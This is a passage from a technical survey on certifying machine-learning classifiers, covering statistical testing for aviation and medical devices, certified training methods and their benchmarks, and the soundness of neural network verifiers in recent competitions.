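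The no-failure test often rejects classifiers that meet the limit. One that misses 1 aircraft in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss. At 1 in 10,000 the chance is 74%. A developer therefore needs a classifier much better than the limit, or a larger test that tolerates some failures. The tester has to fix the sample size and the permitted number of failures beforehand. Extending the sample until the result looks acceptable gives a bad classifier extra chances to pass, as does reusing the same sample after each round of retraining.

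The average failure rate over the whole field can also be below 1 in 1,000 when the classifier always fails on a small group that supplies 1 case in 2,000. A separate guarantee for each of ten groups takes ten samples of 2,995 cases.

### What medical device regulators ask for

Medical device regulators have adopted part of this view. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which coordinates the work of national authorities, sets out ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). RAPS's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025) describes them as practically identical to those that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada presented in 2021. Under the principles, training and test data must be independent, and developers have to consider every source of dependence, including patients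 (3,000 scans from 100 patients are not 3,000 independent cases), hospitals and how the data was acquired.

IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) adds that manufacturers should choose metrics, acceptance thresholds and statistical methods at the planning stage. It distinguishes the loss from the metrics used to evaluate the model. It also describes silent testing, in which the device runs in a hospital's normal workflow but clinicians cannot see its output. This lets a manufacturer collect real cases without affecting treatment.

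The draft sets no universal performance threshold. Whether a measured performance is good enough depends on how serious the condition is, whether a later examination would catch a mistake, and whether the output triggers treatment automatically. Where a doctor makes the final decision, the classifier's own error rate is the wrong metric. IMDRF wants manufacturers to assess the doctor and the device together, because a doctor may rely on the device too much.

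IMDRF does not go as far as Nessler and colleagues. It considers an independent test necessary, but not a substitute for examining how the model was developed. Its principles also call for representative training data, good software engineering and a model design suited to the available data.

### A statistical verifier for landing

In aviation, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) support statistical testing in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, which studies a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They keep the usual aviation stages of checking the data, model and converted program, but treat the network as a black box. They argue that the applicant must be able to trace the model and the test data for certification. They consider records of the training data good internal practice that may not be critical for approval.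 Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company seeking approval for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

The hazard analysis classes a missed runway as a major failure, which is less serious than a hazardous or catastrophic one, and limits it to 1 in 10,000 approaches. A separate certification team keeps the test set of 3,488 real images from nine flights hidden from the developers. This set is far too small to show, by counting failures, that the network meets the limit. If all the images were independent and the network made no mistakes, they would support an upper limit of about 1 failure in 1,160 images. But images from the same landing resemble one another, and nine independent flights without a failure would support only an upper limit of 28% on the failure rate per flight.

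Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate with a statistical verifier, a program that searches simulated conditions for failures:

1. Describe each approach by a few variables with known probabilities. The demonstration uses the distance to the runway and the angle of descent.
2. Simulate an image for one combination, run the network on it and record whether it fails.
3. Fit an inexpensive substitute model that predicts failure for all other combinations, and use it to choose the next case to simulate.
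4. Add up the predicted failures, weighting each by how often its conditions occur.

They stopped the demonstration early, after 33 iterations, with an estimated failure rate of 0.0058, or 58 times the limit. An applicant in this position could either improve the network or switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. The certification team may describe the kind of failure to the developers but should not give them the failed cases for training.

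The method needs far fewer cases than random testing because it makes more assumptions. It assumes that the simulator produces realistic images, that the chosen variables include whatever causes failures, and that the substitute model is right about the conditions between the simulated cases. The estimate of 0.0058 depends on all three assumptions, whereas the confidence limit in the previous calculation needs only independent draws from the field of use and correct answers to compare with. Durand and colleagues recommend flight tests to check the simulator and the predicted boundary between success and failure.

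### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

The main objection to relying on tests is that very low failure rates take too long to confirm, and it predates modern neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is this low would take about three times as long, even if no copy failed during the test.

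Repairing faults as they are found during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program in which each repaired bug left rarer ones behind. The program would have met the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer had no earlier opinion, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

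t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure therefore has a one-half chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. To have even odds of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. Requirements this strict can be reasonable, because at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

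Their argument also weakens the case for relying on a good development process. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this is 92%, far too low for a system whose failure could be catastrophic. Mathematical proofs help, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof can contain errors and applies to a formal description, which may not match the real world.

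In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides whether each answer is correct. A classifier's answers are usually checked against human labels. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect classifier would appear to fail about 300 times in a test of 299,600 cases, and someone would have to re-examine each apparent failure. If the classifier makes the same mistake as the labeller, the test counts the answer as correct.

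### Lower stakes, redundancy and monitoring

Supporters of testing can reply that most classifiers do not face such demands. Xwing's cargo airline flew more than 400 flights a week, so the 29,956 approaches needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 equal about 75 weeks of its flights. TÜV Austria, the certification company where Doms works, proposed an audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The scheme focuses initially on supervised learning for low-risk tasks, according to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025).

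Littlewood and Strigini do not object to this. They never claimed that one numerical limit applies to all systems, and they suggest that authorities could set less strict requirements for some, at least early in their working life. That would be an open political decision about acceptable risk. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop also accepts that testing before use falls short of demonstrating the reliability avionics demands, and asks whether the software itself must be that reliable.

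Redundancy is another possible solution. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote, each of which fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system failure rate is then about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

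The same is likely to hold for classifiers, since low sun can confuse two networks even if their training images differ. The system of Durand and colleagues is better because it compares the camera's result with satellite navigation and a radio landing aid, neither of which depends on visibility. This makes simultaneous failure less likely but does not provide a measured rate of such failures.

Monitoring in service can add evidence that no test before approval could provide, and IMDRF asks for it as a matter of principle. It is valuable partly because earlier assessments may be mistaken. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the analyses behind claims of very rare accidents as "so often wrong". But the evidence accumulates while people are exposed to the risk, and only if someone notices the classifier's mistakes. Retraining also interrupts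 this accumulation because only a new valid test can measure what an update has changed, as Nessler and colleagues point out.

Given these replies, statistical testing is a reasonable basis for approving many classifiers, but not for approving a component whose own failure would be catastrophic. Standards have not fully resolved this tension. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

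### Average inputs and worst inputs

A network can pass a statistical test and fail formal verification without either result being wrong. The network from the section on unproven estimates, with margin 0.7 − 8 · ReLU(x − 0.9), misclassifies every input above 0.9875. If inputs in operation follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, the network fails about once in 25,600 cases and has an 89% chance of passing the 2,995-case test. Passing is the correct result, since the failure rate is far below 1 in 1,000. A verifier still rejects the network because of the counterexample at x = 1.

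The failure rate is the relevant figure when inputs arise by chance, but an attacker who can set x to 1 can make the network fail every time. Nessler and colleagues accept that random samples from the intended distribution cannot measure the risk of an attack, because adversarial inputs usually do not come from that distribution.

Suppose that operating conditions change because a sensor fault moves the average input from 0 to 1.2. The network now fails on about 80% of inputs. The confidence limit no longer applies, because it described the old distribution. A proof that the network is correct for every x between −0.5 and 0.5 is still true, but hardly any inputs now fall in that range.

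A tester can also combine the two methods by drawing fresh inputs at random and counting a success only when the network classifies an input correctly and a verifier proves it locally robust. If 6,400 of 10,000 inputs succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that, for at least about 63.2% of future inputs from the same distribution, the network would classify the input correctly and no change within epsilon would alter the classification. At ten minutes of verification per input, the test could take up to 69 days on one machine.

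## Whether a more accurate training loss gives more certified inputs

The number of inputs a verifier can certify depends heavily on the training loss. Advocates of both proven bounds and unproven estimates try to bring this loss close to the true worst case. Experiments with proven bounds have mostly found that a closer loss yields fewer certified inputs, although one would expect more.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five sound bounds, at an epsilon of 0.3. They ranked the bounds by tightness by applying each one to a single ordinarily trained network. For each bound, they plotted the share of images certified as epsilon grew and took the area under the curve, which is larger for tighter bounds because they certify more images.

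| Bound in the training loss | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous in the weights? | Highly sensitive to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | Yes |
| Wong and Kolter's dual bound | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | Yes |

The hBox bound keeps exact expressions for every neuron whose phase is known and uses intervals for the rest. CROWN-IBP usually shifts to intervals during training, but here it keeps its tighter bound until training ends. Each row uses the same bound for training and certification.

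The loosest bound gave the best network, by more than 16 points over the two tightest. Across six combinations of dataset and network, intervals came first in five and lost the sixth by 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they certified 29.0%, against 20.0% to 24.3% for the other bounds. (CROWN ran out of memory.)

### Why tighter bounds are harder to minimise

A short argument by Jovanović and colleagues shows that when training with a tighter bound certifies fewer inputs, the optimisation must be at fault. If one bound is at least as tight as another on every network, it certifies at least as many inputs on the network where the looser bound does best, so its own best possible result is at least as good. For example, hBox is provably tighter than intervals, so the network trained with intervals would have scored at least 86.8% under hBox. Training with hBox ended at 83.7%, so gradient descent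 failed to find a better network that existed.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss as a function of the weights, one of which is continuity. An example is the output ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1], where w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and intervals give exactly 1. When a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, CROWN encloses the ReLU between straight lines. The lower line is either zero or the neuron's own input, whichever encloses the smaller area. While w is at or below zero, CROWN uses zero and its lower bound is 1. As soon as w passes zero, CROWN uses the other line, and the bound drops from 1 to w, which is close to zero at that point.

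At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 and its slope is 1, so gradient ascent on the bound raises w in small steps, even though lowering w by 0.1 would make the bound jump to 1. In a large network, such a jump can occur at any neuron. The hBox bound also jumps where a neuron changes from undecided to always on and exact expressions replace the intervals.

The other property is sensitivity, which concerns how the final bound changes when the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ along the gradient. With intervals, the bound is piecewise linear in δ. Wong and Kolter's bound and CROWN both use the slope u/(u − l), which is a ratio of two functions of δ. Each later layer sums many such ratios, so the final bound is a ratio of two polynomials. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest degree that these polynomials can reach. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their formula gives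 60,000, compared with 1 for intervals. The degree in a given network may be much lower, but functions of this kind can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

Every bound in the table except intervals has at least one of the two defects. This fits the account, but five bounds are a small sample, and any other defect that only intervals lack would fit equally well. A further experiment by Jovanović and colleagues is more convincing because it changes continuity deliberately. They widened every interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU. In a second version, the widening varied between zero and ω and jumped as the interval's limits moved. The second version is therefore tighter than the first but discontinuous, and another setting controls how often it jumps.

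With ω = 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST images on average over four random seeds. The tighter version with the fewest jumps did better, at 78.3%, but frequent jumps ruined the training. The version with the most jumps certified only 11.3%, about what a network would get by answering "one" for every image. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tight bounds, but none of their modified bounds beat intervals. Fixing CROWN's lower line, for instance, removed the switch between lines but created a new jump elsewhere and loosened the bound.

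### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima cause the trouble, removing them should let tight bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights θ with its average over random shifts of the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + σZ), where Z has independent standard normal entries.

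They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable if the original loss does not grow too fast. In the one-weight example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound at w = 0.1 is about 0.27 and its slope is about −1.6. The gradient now leads left, across the jump, to the better weights. With σ = 0.01, hardly any of the random shifts reach the jump, and the slope stays at about 1. Too large a σ also does harm. On a small trained network, a σ of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum from the CROWN loss, while a σ ten times larger left the loss almost flat.

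Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues approximated it in two ways. PGPE uses only loss values at randomly shifted weights, so it also works for bounds without usable gradients. RGS needs gradients but is up to 40 times faster. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Bound in the training loss | Ordinary gradient | Smoothed, PGPE | Smoothed, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
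| Intervals | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tighter the bound, the better the result across the three bounds, which is good evidence for the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues. But the best smoothed result is only 0.65 points above plain interval training, which needs no sampling of weights. Smoothing also has not replaced interval bounds, which Melis and colleagues still described in June 2026 as the core of all recent leading methods.

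### Why interval training works

Easy optimisation does not explain how a network can do well under such a crude bound. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied what interval training does to the weights. They keep the bounding method fixed and measure how tight it is on each network. To do this, they divide the radius of the smallest box that contains all the network's actual outputs by the radius that intervals compute. A value of 1 means that intervals are exact for that network.

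For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the ratio compares |W₂W₁| with |W₂||W₁|. Suppose one input feeds two hidden neurons with weight 1 each, and these feed the output with weights 1 and −0.5. The input's actual effect on the output is 0.5, but interval bounds give 1.5, so the ratio is one third. With output weights of 1 and 0.5, the ratio would be 1. Mao and colleagues prove that interval bounds are exact if and only if, for each input and output, all paths between them change the output in the same direction.

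A network that meets this condition can represent far fewer patterns, which helps explain why interval training lowers standard accuracy. For example, with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, there are 100 input-output pairs, and in each the input either raises or lowers the output. For intervals to be exact, only 19 of these 100 signs can be chosen freely, and they determine the other 81.

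In Mao and colleagues' experiments on ReLU networks, interval training raised the ratio almost to 1, while adversarial training barely raised it. Methods such as SABR, which pass a smaller box through the network, raised it less than full interval training and produced better networks. The increase depended mainly on the size of the box. Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generally require such a high ratio. Full interval training restricts the weights more than it needs to, and a smaller box relaxes the restriction but makes the training bound unsound.

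They also show that the ratio falls exponentially with depth in untrained linear networks. This agrees with their finding that certified accuracy improved with network width but not with depth.

### Closer estimates without soundness

Unproven estimates avoid much of this drawback, so accuracy might matter more for them than for sound bounds. Two earlier papers seem to disagree about this. The one that introduced TAPS measured how far each method's loss was from the true worst-case loss on a small convolutional network. TAPS was closest, followed by SABR, and intervals were much further off. Methods with smaller errors had higher certified accuracy. In their paper on expressive losses, De Palma and colleagues instead varied the weight α that moves a loss from the attack towards the interval bound. They found that a closer approximation to the worst-case loss did not reliably give a better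 network.

Both findings can be true because the TAPS comparison covers a few methods, each at one chosen setting, whereas De Palma and colleagues varied the setting within a method. A method with a more accurate loss can certify more inputs than the others even if its own best setting is not its most accurate one.

A perfectly accurate training loss might also be undesirable, because it does not distinguish between equally robust networks that differ in how easy they are to certify. The two-neuron example from the beginning and its rewritten one-neuron version compute the same margin on [−1, 1]. Both have a worst-case loss of 0.474, so training on the exact loss would not favor either network, although plain intervals can certify only the second. MTL-IBP averages the attack loss and the interval loss. If the attack finds the worst input, MTL-IBP gives 1.008 for the first network and 0.474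 for the second at α = 0.5. Its overestimate for the first network pushes training towards a version that is easier to prove robust, which matters whenever the verifier has limited time.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained these methods on a larger network in *CTBENCH*. TAPS certified the most images on MNIST, with 98.52% at an epsilon of 0.1 and 93.95% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it certified 61.27%, less than SABR's 63.61%. On TinyImageNet it certified 21.58%, slightly more than SABR but well below MTL-IBP's 27.73%. If the methods rank the same by estimation error on the larger network as on the small one, the method with the most accurate loss certified the most images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet.

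### Comparisons under common tuning

Many published comparisons are unreliable because many methods were poorly tuned and researchers copied competitors' figures from earlier papers that used other verifiers and time limits. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues put six certified training methods, including a combination of SABR and TAPS, into one library with the same seven-layer convolutional network and verifier, and tuned each systematically. They also corrected two faults that only a close reading of existing code would have revealed, both in how it handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch of examples.

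Every method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so the result of comparing one network per method depends on which trade-off each researcher chose. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared *Pareto fronts*. A network is on a method's front if none of the method's other networks is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

To find each front, they ran an automated search three times with 100 trials each, or 300 trials per benchmark. The search varied the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the strength of the attack, the epsilon used in training and the settings specific to each method. Fully verifying every trial's network would have taken too long, so the search used sound bounds that were quick to compute. Only the most promising networks then went to a complete verifier, which had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

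The table gives certified accuracy. The last column shows the highest figure among the networks that Kaulen and colleagues set beside earlier results.

| Dataset and epsilon | Method | Earlier papers | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 52.85% | 55.99% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 60.94% |
| | SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 64.54% |
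| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 33.38% | 32.59% | 34.41% |
| | SABR | 35.13% | 35.34% | 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.44% | 35.41% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals | 17.87% | 19.82% | 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 17.93% | 22.14% | 22.20% |
| | SABR | 20.46% | 20.96% | 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 26.09% | 27.73% | 30.67% |

At the two small epsilons, the unproven estimates still give much higher certified accuracy than interval training. MTL-IBP certifies eight to nine points more in both retuned columns, and its standard accuracy is higher too. At 8/255, in the last column, the certified accuracies of all four methods are within about a point of one another. Interval training is nominally first, but MTL-IBP has about three points more standard accuracy, 54.18% against 50.98%. On MNIST at 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues again found that well-tuned interval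 training matched the newer methods.

For nearly all earlier results, the search found a network at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on one. The exceptions were mostly at an epsilon of 8/255, where the search often found networks with higher standard accuracy but similar certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large epsilons has stalled since interval training first appeared.

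SABR's lead over intervals on TinyImageNet depended heavily on tuning. It was about one point in CTBENCH and more than seven with the wider search, without any change to the method. So even a comparison under the same conditions can underrate a method if the search leaves out the settings that suit it.

The CROWN-IBP results also show that looser bounds do not always give more certified inputs. At an epsilon of 2/255, after thorough tuning, training with CROWN-IBP's tighter bound certified five percentage points more inputs than training with intervals. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best CROWN-IBP settings at this epsilon kept substantial weight on the tighter bound until the end of training, while at 8/255 training had to shift almost entirely to intervals. Jovanović and colleagues had tested only large epsilons, so their ranking may not carry over to small ones.

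### Tuning on test images and the luck of the seed

Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test set, a practice that is usual in this field but that they call problematic. With 300 trials, some settings will look good partly because they happen to suit those images. To see how much this matters, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, and used the test set only for the final measurement.

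The results got worse, with the fronts from test-set tuning dominating the new ones in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated how well these methods work on new data. Setting aside a fifth of the images may also explain some of the drop, because it can leave less data for training. Still, a developer who reads that a method certifies 64.5% of CIFAR-10 should expect somewhat less on new images. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the figures, because tuning on the test set helped all of them.

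Random seeds also add chance variation to the results. Le and Cao compared the spread in their experiment with the gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 percentage points. The standard deviation across Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks was 28.9 points, and it reached 11.8 points on the task of detecting frost in photographs of Mars. They argue that the claimed gains are therefore unconvincing.

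This comparison is unfair to certified training, because Le and Cao used ordinary cross-entropy, which does not train a network to be easy to verify. When the loss includes a bound, the spread is much smaller. In the widened-interval experiment by Jovanović and colleagues, the standard deviation over four seeds was 0.3 to 0.6 points when the widening was negligible. De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist gave similarly narrow ranges. A lead of eight points at 2/255 is far outside this variation, but the differences of a few tenths at 8/255 are too small to rank methods by.

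Le and Cao's other experiment is a warning against picking the best seed. They split their 100 test images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was very strong for MNIST but weak for the Mars photographs, although the paper gives the latter as 31.1% in one place and 45.5% in another.

### When the final check runs out of time

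An unproven estimate is useful only if the verifier can finish its checks. For a new benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ran out of time. These unfinished checks alone took about 35 days of computing.

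The last column below gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly but would misclassify after some allowed change. It follows from the other three columns if every remaining check ended in a proof or a counterexample.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time | Correct but refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
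| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

The two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 show why certified accuracy can mislead. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may be more robust. If every image whose check did not finish were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.61% of images and the narrower one on 72.62%. Nobody can tell which is more robust without a faster verifier. A developer who needs certificates today is still better off with the narrower network, because more of its images have been proven robust.

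More computing time would help much less at 8/255. Only about 1.3% of those checks were unfinished, so a perfect verifier could add no more than that. The networks misclassify more than 40% of the images to begin with, and another fifth have a counterexample, so any larger gain has to come from better training.

Longer time limits also have diminishing returns when comparing methods. A 100-second limit left the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues unchanged and cut the time needed to verify the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours.

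These results favour training on unproven estimates of the worst-case loss at small epsilons, if a developer wants the most certificates and can wait for slow verification. At 8/255 the case for giving up soundness is weak, because interval training certifies as many images and its loss is still a proven upper bound on the worst-case training loss. MTL-IBP's standard accuracy is a few points higher, though, which may be enough for some users to prefer it.

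Unproven estimates are more accurate and also restrict the weights less, and the experiments described here do not separate these two possible reasons for their better results. The experiments also do not rule out that a tight sound bound could do as well. Smoothing made CROWN the best of three bounds, and CROWN-IBP gained almost seven points at 2/255 over its earlier published figure through better tuning alone. The poor record of tight bounds may therefore be due as much to the optimisers and settings of the time as to the bounds themselves.

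## Whether the verifier's verdict can be trusted

Even if a verifier's algorithm is sound, it can return a false proof, because the program that implements it may have bugs and the computer rounds its numbers. A developer who trains on an unproven estimate relies on the verifier for every guarantee, since nothing in the training would expose a false proof. Training on a proven bound has the same problem, since a program computes the bound too, but the problem is milder because interval arithmetic is much easier to program than branch and bound.

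### How a sound method can produce a false proof

The simplest reason a verifier's verdict can be wrong is a programming error. Many image networks contain average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of numbers with its average. For example, if the numbers are 1, 0, 0, 1 and a window of two moves one place at a time, the averages are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the programmer assumed that windows never overlap, the verifier moves the window two places at a time and gets only 0.5 and 0.5. Any bound computed from these averages may be wrong because the zero is missing.

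Rounding can also cause a false proof. Networks usually store numbers in a 32-bit format that keeps 24 binary digits. Write t for 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. In this format t + 1 comes out as t, because the exact sum needs a 25th digit. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums of this kind to show that the result of an addition can depend on its order. Suppose that the margin of the correct class is

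0.5 − (t + 1 − t).

The exact margin is −0.5, so the network misclassifies the input. A verifier that adds the terms in the bracket from left to right gets 0 for the bracket and 0.5 for the margin, so it reports a proof. If it subtracts t from t first and then adds 1, it gets the correct margin of −0.5.

Verifiers can avoid this error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The next number above t in the 32-bit format is t + 2, so the verifier places t + 1 in [t, t + 2], the bracket in [0, 2] and the margin in [−1.5, 0.5]. The margin's lower limit is negative, so the verifier does not produce a proof.

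Careful rounding in the verifier does not help when the deployed network computes something different from the network the verifier checked. For example, the margin might be (t + 1 − t) − 0.5, with t so large that t + 1 rounds to t in the 32-bit format. The exact margin is 0.5, so a proof that it is positive is correct. But a deployed network that adds from left to right in that format gets −0.5 and misclassifies the input. EASA addresses this kind of difference by requiring separate verification of the inference model.

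### Counterexamples that attacks do not find

A false proof is easy to detect if somebody has a counterexample. On hard problems, often only one verifier reports a proof and no attack finds a counterexample, so nobody can tell whether the proof is correct. In the 2023 verification competition, for example, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other participant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

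Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with counterexamples known in advance. They started from random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with random labels. For ten inputs per network, they chose a point near a corner of the allowed box by moving every number up or down by at least 98% of epsilon. They then trained the network on two losses together:

- The first pushes a wrong class into the lead at the planted point, but only by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find.
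- The second is adversarial training. Training only on the latest inputs that the attack had found undid earlier corrections, so the loss includes those from up to 300 recent passes over the data.

To keep counterexamples hidden, training had to include earlier inputs in the second loss and limit the wrong class's lead. In four test configurations, no counterexample stayed hidden when the second loss used only the latest inputs, and on average at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden without the limit.

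Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks, including one with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, and kept only the planted counterexamples that remained hidden, 206 in 26 networks. They also included ten ordinary inputs per network so that verifier developers could not assume every property was false. In two networks they examined closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input the network classifies correctly.

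The tests covered α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. The table lists the networks on which a verifier reported false proofs. Where an entry has two figures, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second is for splitting on the input region.

| Network and epsilon | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
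| Average pooling, 25 inputs, 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh activation, 75 inputs, 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, but neither supports the vision transformers. No verifier produced one on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling, which are closest to those used in most research on certified training.

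The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. It assumed that pooling windows never overlap and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

The shared library also weakens the common safeguard of comparing verdicts from several verifiers. Here, two leading verifiers agreed on false proofs because both relied on the same faulty code.

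Passing SoundnessBench is only modest evidence of soundness. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added faults to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the faulty verifiers on four convolutional networks. In one experiment, branch and bound discarded a random share of the new subproblems at every step. The benchmark first exposed this fault when the share reached between 38% and 45%, depending on the network and verifier. In another, the verifier shrank epsilon and the intervals inside the network, and the benchmark first exposed this at reductions of 26% to 50%. A verifier with a smaller fault could therefore pass the benchmark and still produce false proofs elsewhere.

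### The verdicts of the 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP 2026, a tool received 10 points for each correct verdict and lost 150 for each incorrect one. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. A tool therefore lost points for a claimed proof only if another tool could refute it. A tool that guessed "proven" would gain points on average if competitors refuted fewer than one in 16 of its guesses.

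Ladner and colleagues count the penalised verdicts in the main track under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample.

| Tool | Penalised verdicts | Benchmarks concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 verdicts on safeNLP (sentence classifiers) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
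| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images of digits, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generated images |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Tools lost points both for false proofs and for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample, so the 1,135 penalties are not all false proofs. The second error is less dangerous because it does not lead anyone to trust a bad network. Agate's developer reports that a late bug in the code for writing counterexamples made them invalid. The safeNLP figures fit this explanation, since Agate received 661 penalties there and the best tools refuted 662 properties.

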